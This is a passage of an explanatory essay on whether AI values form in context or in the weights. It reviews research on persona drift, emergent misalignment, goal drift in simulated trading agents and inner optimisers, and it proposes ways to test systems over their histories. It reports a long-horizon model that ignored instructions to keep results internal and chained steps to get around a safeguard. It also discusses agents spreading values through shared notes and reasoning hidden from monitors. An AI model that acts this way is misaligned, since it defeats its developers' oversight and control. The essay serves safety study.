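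The most useful comparison for values tested prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples on MT-Bench, which measures helpfulness rather than values in general. With high-quality examples, the two methods did about equally well on first requests, but fine-tuning did much better on follow-ups. This is still relevant to values because a value that a model holds across inputs should carry over to situations the examples did not show, and the fine-tuned models came closer to doing this.

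### Prior odds and contrary examples

Post-training gives a model a default character, which a prompt has to overcome to bring out a different one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* models this as Bayesian inference, with the weights setting the starting odds and the context supplying evidence.

Take a harmless trait, such as preferring rain to sunshine. Suppose that the odds are 1000 to 1 against a model answering as a rain lover would. The prompt then gives examples of questions about the weather with a rain lover's answers, and each example doubles the odds in favour of the trait. After $N$ examples, the probability of a rain lover's answer is

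$$p = \frac{2^N}{1000 + 2^N}$$

This is about 3% after 5 examples, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15. Each example multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the model's behaviour hardly changes at first and then changes quickly.

The fitted model departs from this simple one because later examples count for less. Its equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the logarithm of the starting odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the effect of each extra example shrinks. The term $a\,m$ represents activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards a trait. The simple model has no steering and an $\alpha$ of zero. For illustration, if $\alpha$ were 0.5, the evidence would grow with the square root of the number of examples, and the same model would need many more examples.

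| Probability of a rain lover's answer | Examples needed if $\alpha = 0$ | Examples needed if $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 25 |
| 51% | 10 | 100 |
| 97% | 15 | 225 |

In the main experiments, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples. Each example asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and included the yes-or-no answer that fitted a particular character. The five characters included a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on data left out of the fitting, but those data differed from the fitted data only in the strength of the steering. The result shows that the equation describes these characters well, but doesn't show whether it can predict how a model will respond to a new one. The researchers fitted the equation to averages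 over many prompts, and all the models had fewer than ten billion weights.

Many contrary examples can also weaken refusals that developers have trained into a model.

In this account, training and context contribute to the same sum. If post-training had made the odds against loving rain a million to one instead of a thousand to one, the simple model would need about 20 examples instead of 10 to reach even odds. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it would need about 400 instead of 100. The higher odds would only delay the change, provided the equation still held over so many examples.

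The experiment is weak evidence that the model's values changed. A person who had read a hundred answers by a rain lover could give the next one without coming to like rain. The probability in the equation may describe which character the model predicts is speaking. The test also did not require the model to act on its answers.

### Narrow examples and broad changes

A change that spread beyond the subject of the examples would be a stronger sign of changed values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found such an effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, with fine-tuning. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model gave harmful or disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Later that year, Afonin and colleagues found that narrow examples in a prompt can also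 broadly change a model's behavior, although the weights stay fixed.

A change of character would explain this. If bad work in one field makes it more likely that the speaker is careless or malicious, the model should also expect that speaker to behave badly in other fields. Copying the examples would not explain it, because the new questions are about other subjects.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation for fine-tuning. It identifies a set of directions in a model's activations that existed before the harmful training. Removing the activations along these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding activations along them to a model without this training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. The harmful training apparently made the model adopt a persona it could already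 express.

The evidence that Marks and colleagues cited suggests that examples in a prompt may work through the same directions. If so, Afonin and colleagues' result would show that a context can replace the whole character a model enacts, not just change its answers on one subject, but it would not show that the context had created a value. While the examples remain, someone relying on the model might still see no difference between a harmful character and harmful values.

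### Conversations that move a model away from its default

Ordinary conversations can also change a model's character, even when nobody has chosen examples to change it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play many characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its average activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over all these roles from the activations of the default Assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default character.

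The researchers then had three other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned them about the nature of AI.

Most of this movement may be a response to what the user has just said, even though it looks like gradual change. The content of the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. If so, the process is unlike the way experience shapes a person's character. But the latest message itself depends on the earlier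 conversation, so a cleaner test would send the same message after different conversations.

A model can return quickly to its default Assistant persona. In one case, Qwen was playing an unscrupulous information broker and had been giving unethical advice. As the user asked for ordinary explanations, the model moved back towards the Assistant, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

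Distance from the Assistant does not measure values. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many roles, a model's position after its first reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered harmful requests in its second reply.

To test whether leaving the default character causes harmful answers, the researchers stopped the models from moving too far. If $h$ is the activations at one layer, $v$ the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ the lowest position allowed, they replaced $h$ with

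$$h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position. If $v$ has length 1, the position is 2 and the limit is 5, the formula adds three units of $v$ and brings the position up to 5. A position of 6 stays as it is. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of ability. In one simulated conversation, Llama had ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With the limit in place, it recognised the signs of distress. Losing the Assistant character was therefore at least part of the cause.

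The axis exists even before post-training. This helps explain why Lin and colleagues' short prompt worked so well, since pretraining had already supplied most of the character.

Lu and colleagues used simulated users and non-frontier models. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real coding sessions and tested 23 models on one of them, which ran to 1,242 user turns. The researchers copied the session at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They compared its answer with the one it gave after filler text of the same length. A model might name Python after the session even though it had said after the filler that it had no preferences.

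In 17 of the 23 models, answers were at least 0.3 points less typical of the trained assistant on a scale from 0 to 3. The change often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily after that. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect. If a model were developing a taste from its experience, the content and order of that experience should matter more. A brief reminder of the intended behaviour also restored the usual manner in nearly every model measured. Ding and colleagues describe the change as one in how the assistant talks, and their results fit that description better than a change of values. It isn't clear that naming Python goes against anything the model values, because the claim to have no preferences also comes from training.

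Long conversations can also bring a model back to its default, as Kovač and colleagues' value questionnaires suggested, so length alone does not determine the direction of drift. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over 100 turns, and models told to be cold became warmer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models depart significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because they attend less to the opening prompt as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the view that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever form training reinforced most.

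### Agents that lose track of a goal

Conversations mostly show what a model says, but Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured what models do by having them manage a simulated share portfolio. The opening prompt told the model either to minimise carbon emissions or to maximise profit. The model then received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change.

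The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the budget that went to suitable companies without pressure and $\phi_e$ the share with it, the drift is

$$\phi_b - \phi_e$$

or zero if the pressure made no difference or helped. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Explicitly telling the models to ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift, so some of it may have been a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction. Most employers who ask for profit would still want a manager to listen to stakeholders.

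Appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, such as a claim in an email that higher returns would help pension funds, worked better than blunt demands. This suggests that the context succeeded partly by drawing on values that post-training had put in the weights.

In a harder test, models had to pursue profit first so that they could reduce emissions later, and then switch to reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues wanted to know whether the models would come to value profit for its own sake, as someone who takes a job for the money may come to care about the work. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Models more often failed to sell the old shares than bought the wrong new ones.

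Arike and colleagues tested whether the drift came from distance from the opening prompt or from models' tendency to continue whatever pattern of behaviour they find in their context. Replacing the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length caused little drift, so distance was probably not the main cause. When they instead kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with a nonsense sentence, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This points to the second explanation, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

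If copying explains the drift, the models need not have adopted profit as a goal, just as they wrote nonsense without having that as a goal. The drift affected more than purchases, however. When the researchers asked the models at the end what their goal was, those that had drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, by contrast, the models' stated preferences had no effect on their work. But the original goal had also come from the context, so the test shows that one part of a context can override another without showing what would happen to a value stored in the weights.

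### Resistance in newer models

Newer models resist the same pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and stated the goal even more explicitly. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit, while GPT-4o mini did.

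The result changed when the newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen and Gemini without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the right goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test in which the goal changed.

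Menon and colleagues also tested how a model's own past behaviour influences it. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the opening prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit.

Of these results, this one looks most like the way experience shapes a person. The models' own record of profitable trades outweighed a direct instruction, somewhat as a habit can outlast the reason for it. But Claude usually switched to following the new instruction when it could reason before acting. This would be less surprising if the version that couldn't reason first had overlooked the instruction than if it had come to value profit. The researchers could not tell whether the models that failed had noticed the change.

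These experiments used ten runs per condition, and the models all date from 2025. A similar experiment about hospital triage suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. The results support the limited conclusion that newer models are better at keeping a stated goal when presented with arguments against it, but may still follow a bad example in their own history.

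Keeping to a goal in the prompt can require a model to act against the values in its weights. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents drift more from instructions that conflict with their own values. In such cases, goal drift may be the model returning to a priority it learned in training.

### How a deployed assistant responds to users' values

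Researchers design pressure tests to make models fail, so the results are weak evidence about everyday use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended on judgement as well as facts. Most were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations and classified how the assistant responded to any values the user expressed.

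The published percentages add up to 64.3%, the share of conversations in which users expressed values. The last column of the table gives them as percentages of those conversations alone.

| Response to the user's values | Share of all conversations | Share where users expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
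| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Reframing means accepting a user's concern but suggesting another way to look at it. It was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance was most common when users wanted harmful or unethical content. These users expressed values such as rule-breaking and moral nihilism.

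Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of conversations where it supported the user's values and 15.3% of those where it reframed them, but in only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this matching was appropriate or sycophantic. They also could not tell who had raised a value first, so the figures do not measure how often a user changed what Claude expressed.

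Claude expressed some values, including helpfulness and transparency, across many kinds of task, but others depended on the subject. It tended to express "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. This variation can occur without a change in values, just as a teacher who cares about both accuracy and kindness may stress accuracy in a history lesson and kindness in a playground dispute.

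Strong resistance is better evidence that some values come from the weights, because Claude is defending something the user's text doesn't favour. We can't infer much about how firmly Claude holds those values from how rarely it resists, since most users never challenge them. To measure that, the researchers would need to know how many users pressed Claude to abandon a value, and how often Claude did so. The study also found that Claude sometimes expressed undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 in this sample. The researchers reported possible attempts to get around Claude's training to Anthropic's safety teams.

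## What follows for alignment if values form in a context

Claude expressed undesirable values in very few of the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied. But a developer also has to worry about what a model will value by the end of conversations that nobody has had yet. If values form in a context, testing a model before release may reveal little about this. On the other hand, people can read and edit a context much more easily than weights.

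### The case for pessimism

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers shape only the outer loop, which is training.
2. A model's operative values form in the inner loop, while it reads and acts.
3. In use, the inner loop meets circumstances that training did not include.
4. Therefore training cannot guarantee the values on which the model will act.

Human evolution is the usual illustration. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people with access to contraceptives choose to have few children or none. Selection shaped human likes and dislikes before contraceptives existed, and those same preferences can lead people to have fewer children now that contraceptives are available.

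Pope thinks this illustration is faulty. Each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so he compares a modern person and a distant ancestor to two separately trained networks, not to one network before and after release. His objection depends on treating a lifetime of learning as the counterpart of training the weights. If a lifetime corresponds to the context instead, the ancestor and the modern person are like the same weights with two different contexts, as happens when a model is in use.

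Training can't guarantee how a model will respond to every new input, even if all its values are in the weights. The argument only adds another way to fail, in which a new situation changes what the model is trying to do. How much this matters depends on how far each premise is true.

Developers shape the inner loop as well as the outer loop. They write the instructions that open a context and decide which stored notes the software inserts. In reinforcement learning they also score what the model did within a context, and the score changes the weights, a mechanism evolution lacked. But much of a context comes from users, websites and other AI systems, and developers have far less control over those parts.

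The evidence that operative values form in the inner loop is mixed. Contexts can greatly change the values a model expresses, but models often return to a default character, and newer ones keep to a stated goal better. Every context also starts from the same trained model. After post-training, that model already tends to refuse to help with fraud, for example, so a context would have to overcome that tendency. The model is therefore more like an honest adult who joins a dishonest company than like a newborn, whose upbringing has to supply its values. The drawback of a shared starting point is that a text that leads one copy of a model astray will probably do the same to the others, whereas people differ, so a bad influence that works on one may fail on another.

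New circumstances are certain to arise, and testing will miss some that matter. If a fraction $p$ of contexts produce harmful values, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen test contexts include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one context in a million is harmful, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including one. Over 100 million conversations, the developer should still expect about 100 harmful ones.

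A developer who finds that a model has formed bad values in a context can rerun or discard that context, which no one can do with a person's childhood. Suppose that a model starts to deceive a customer at message 300. The developer can copy the context up to message 299, remove one document, run the model again and see whether the deception disappears. The developer can also start again with a new context, but that doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as sending an email, or remove notes that it saved elsewhere.

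### Inner optimisers and Pope's three conditions

Some writers fear a sudden change more than a gradual one. They worry that training could produce an inner process that becomes far more capable than training itself and pursues its own aims.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) supplies the standard terms. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. A trained network that itself runs a search is a mesa-optimiser, which other writers call an inner optimiser. Von Oswald and colleagues applied the term "mesa-optimiser" to their one-layer network. A network that plans journeys would be a mesa-optimiser if it compared many routes by length before choosing one. An image classifier is usually not an optimiser, although training optimised it.

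The inner optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training. If every training map showed only public roads, a network that looks for the shortest route and one that looks for the shortest legal route would score equally well. On a map that includes private roads, the first might send drivers down them illegally. Inner alignment is the task of making sure the inner optimiser has the right objective.

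Pope's essay on evolution addresses the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly broaden and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this point to how quickly human abilities grew beyond what evolution had produced. Pope attributes that speed to culture. At two updates a second over 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, and before culture almost all of this learning was lost when the person died. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of it, culture would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

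To repeat this jump for the same reasons, Pope argues, an AI developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimiser whose own objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process has.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about performance. The meta-learning method MAML, for example, originally used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same results with almost no inner loop.

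One reader of Pope's essay asked whether reasoning models had changed the picture, suggesting that their extremely long chains of thought, the intermediate steps they write, come close to meeting all three conditions on hard problems. Another reader replied that developers can train a model on the contents of its chain of thought as well as on the result, while evolution cannot use what an animal saw or thought. This reader added that the model doesn't start each chain from random weights, so it keeps whatever it has learned about human values.

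The second reader's view fits the numbers better. Even if a model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before its weights next change, and each token counts as a full step of learning, Pope's figure for a human generation is still 12,000 times larger. Developers usually collect many chains of reasoning before each update, but those chains do not build on one another. Pope also used "inner optimiser" to mean the process that changes a brain's connections, and he explicitly excluded anything like human in-context learning.

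Of the conditions, supervision is the one chains of thought could come closest to meeting. The reader who defended the differences also expected developers to let models reason in internal representations, because English is not the best medium for every problem. Developers could then no longer train on readable contents. Such training is also risky, because a model penalised for writing down a plan might learn to follow it without writing it down.

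A third reader thought that Pope's conditions were too strict, and that an inner process need not be free of supervision if it runs so much faster than the outer one that corrections come too late. A released model with fixed weights always meets this condition within a context, because its weights can't be updated before the context ends. Pope doubted that in-context learning by itself could cause an explosion in ability, since the model can only draw on what training made possible. Astra's success with unfamiliar games suggests that training can make a lot possible, but those games are small.

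Current systems therefore seem far from meeting all three conditions at once. This is reassuring about a sudden jump in ability like the human one, but much less reassuring about values, because a model's priorities could change gradually without such a jump.

### The case for optimism

If a model's values form in text, people can read that text to inspect the values and can write text to supply them. Correcting a sentence takes almost no work compared with training the model again. The 671-word prompt that Lin and colleagues used shows how much a short text can shape at least the character a model expresses.

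Several researchers have made a related case about what AI agents store as they work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, distinguishes readable changes from opaque ones, and limited changes from those that could take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. People can usually read notes in plain language, and a developer can delete them. Such notes also give a monitor something to check besides the model's actions. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore favours methods that make text more attractive than weights as a place for an agent to store what it learns.

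But someone who can read a text may still not know what it will do to a model. In Ding and colleagues' coding session, a long record of ordinary programming made models more willing to name a favourite language, though no sentence in it told them to have favourites. Examples of narrow misbehaviour can likewise change a model's conduct on subjects the examples never mention. In such cases the text causes the change, but a reader would not recognise the cause without running the model.

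An agent might produce 10 million tokens in a long run, which would take a person about 500 hours to read. Developers therefore have to rely on other models to do most of the reading.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for very long periods, to which the company gave staff limited access. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only within the company, but the model followed the task's instructions to publish them. In another, each step could look acceptable even though the steps together got around a safeguard. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed these failures, and the company paused access.

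This is evidence for both sides. In the second case, the model wrote openly in its comments and reasoning that it was avoiding the safeguard, so a reader could have caught it. OpenAI responded with a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it. When it replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But it gives no figures, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

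OpenAI attributes the failures mainly to persistence in pursuing the user's goal, a tendency that came from training, so they do not show that the model acquired new values during its work. OpenAI also found that models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. So a value that developers supply in text may need support from the weights to last.

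*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why this might happen. In its analysis, a model forgets an early task because later tasks change how much weight the early examples receive, even though those examples are still in the context. More examples of each task reduce random error but do not remove the forgetting, which is worse when later tasks resemble the early one. The analysis concerns prediction, so applying it to values is speculative. If it does apply, an agent might be most likely to forget one client's rules while working for similar clients with different rules.

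### Saved conclusions and shared memories

If an agent saves notes, a developer can't rely on the end of a context to remove a harmful change in the agent's values. Suppose an agent has instructions to be both helpful and honest, and meets a customer who would be happier with a lie. It reasons that helpfulness matters more than honesty and records this in its notes as a general principle. In its next context, the agent reads the note and treats the principle as settled.

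This is a simple case of what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls value systematisation, Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done this. The result may be an improvement, such as greater concern for animals, or it may be monstrous. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic encourages some reflection of this kind, hoping that the model will examine its core values and endorse them. The essay acknowledges that other researchers doubt whether agents will often question their highest goals. If they do, a plain-language note at least gives people a chance to notice the change.

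Shared memories could spread a change in values from one copy of a model to many. Coding agents already read the same instruction files, and an agent that can edit such a file can influence the others. Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay summarises, points out that some values are more likely to spread than others, because an agent that wants to influence future copies has a reason to write its values into the shared memory. Chatbot characters have already spread by persuading users to pass on the prompts that produce them.

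An agent whose acquired character is stored in a few text files can be copied by copying those files, without anyone having to steal the model's weights. Storing values as text therefore makes them easy for an agent to spread, as well as easy for developers to supply.

The optimistic argument fails altogether if the memory is not text. An agent might store activations and later read them back without producing any tokens, so it could reason at length and leave nothing for a monitor to read. Stored activations need not be completely opaque, since those in *Cartridges* correspond to a known document, but a reader would need special methods to find out what an agent had added.

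### When the weights change in use

Companies may not be content with models that learn only through text in their context. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights, its memory or the software around it. Agents that keep notes already qualify, though only weakly. Byrnes doubts that language models could ever invent new fields of knowledge and build further fields on them, as people have done over thousands of years, but he thinks they would have to keep updating their weights to do it.

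Such updates would blur the distinction between values in the weights and values in the context. For example, a sales assistant might work all Tuesday for a manager who praises aggressive tactics. Overnight, software trains it on those conversations, and on Wednesday the assistant is pushy with a different manager who has said nothing about tactics. The priority on aggressive selling formed in a context and is now in the weights. This sequence is closer to human learning than anything a model with fixed weights can do, because it includes a counterpart of consolidation. It also fits neither mapping neatly, since the lifetime now includes both the context and some of the training.

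Stephanie Chan, who led the Omniglot experiments on bursty data, gave a talk called *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In the abstract, she proposes that in-context learning can protect older knowledge when weights change. A model that has identified its task from the context can direct the update to what that task requires. This agrees with Russin and colleagues' finding that success in context leaves less error to drive changes in the weights. If the same holds for values, a model that recognises a cruel speech as part of a play might change less after training on it than one that takes the speech at face value. Nobody seems to have tested this.

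The talk's other subject was how continual learning would affect alignment. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the slides for an earlier version, Chan (2026) points out that developers test a model and apply reinforcement learning before release, and that both are too expensive to repeat constantly. In one of her scenarios, each Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

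The side effects of ordinary fine-tuning give some idea of what to expect from models that learn on the job. Chan cites a finding that training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) mentions a stranger case: rewarding a "nerdy" conversational style made a model talk more about goblins. Learning on the job would add incentives that no developer chose. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about their time, and a model rewarded the same way might too.

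Developers could respond by giving the model a small amount of character training each day before it returns to work. Chan suggests a more lasting solution based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, with logic and fundamental values near the centre and everyday facts at the edge. A model could revise the edge freely while its centre changed slowly or not at all. Nobody yet knows how to separate the two reliably in a network. A fixed centre would also preserve any mistakes developers had put there, so Chan's question of how flexible a model's values should be is partly ethical.

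### Testing histories as well as models

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the problem for testing with a simple formula. Let $z_{s,t}$ be everything that a system has retained after turn $t$ of session $s$, including its context, stored notes and any changes to its weights. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is then

$$p(y \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

A test at release measures the model's priorities only in its starting state, $z_{0,0}$. A user who first interacts with the model after three months of work will find it in a different state, perhaps with different priorities.

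A short test can mislead. With the rain-loving character described earlier, the model's answers barely changed over the first five examples but changed quickly after that, so a tester who stopped at five would conclude that the examples hardly mattered. But testing every possible history isn't feasible. If each session could go in ten importantly different ways, six sessions would produce a million histories.

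Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to sample histories instead. Evaluators would run many copies of a system through long series of sessions, some scripted, some with simulated users and some in which the system chooses what to do next. At intervals they would switch off each copy's learning and measure its abilities and tendencies. The results would show which kinds of experience lead to trouble, and evaluators could use them to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the equation from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* as an early example of such prediction within a single context.

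Switching off learning during a test also answers one of Chan's worries, that a model tested repeatedly might adapt to the tests. Evaluators could go further and test a copy of the system, then delete the copy, so that the working system is never exposed to the test.

Chan also recommends checking that a system's answers stay the same under changes that should not matter. If $f$ is such a change, a system that answers $x$ with $y$ should also answer $f(x)$ with $y$. Her example is a self-driving car that should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws have changed. For values, an evaluator could test whether an online shop's assistant still tells a customer about an overpayment after a month of poor sales. The evaluator does not need a list of correct answers for every situation, but does have to decide which changes should not matter.

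*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a benchmark for abilities, measures a system's initial ability separately from its improvement with experience, then checks whether the improvement survives a change in the system's surroundings. A comparable test for values would measure a model's priorities at release, how much they changed over a series of jobs, and how much of that change remained in a new job. The last measurement would help distinguish a value the model had acquired from a role it played only while the work called for it.

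Sampling may still miss the histories that matter. Small differences between two histories could grow until the systems behave very differently, as small disturbances do in the weather. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour and reach a harmful one only from starting points that the evaluators never tried. Evaluators therefore can't rule out a harmful pattern by collecting good histories, though a single bad one would prove that it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not know how common these problems are in practice, and want evaluators to test today's systems to find out.

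Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend building systems whose changes are easier to predict. A developer could limit how much experience a system accumulates before a new test, or have it stop learning and return to an earlier state when its behaviour departs from the forecast. OpenAI's pause followed the same principle, although people at the company made the decision. These limits would sometimes prevent a system from learning something useful, and developers are free to ignore them. Pacchiardi and colleagues think market and reputational pressure may persuade some developers, but not all, to adopt the limits, and that reaching the rest will probably require outside governance.
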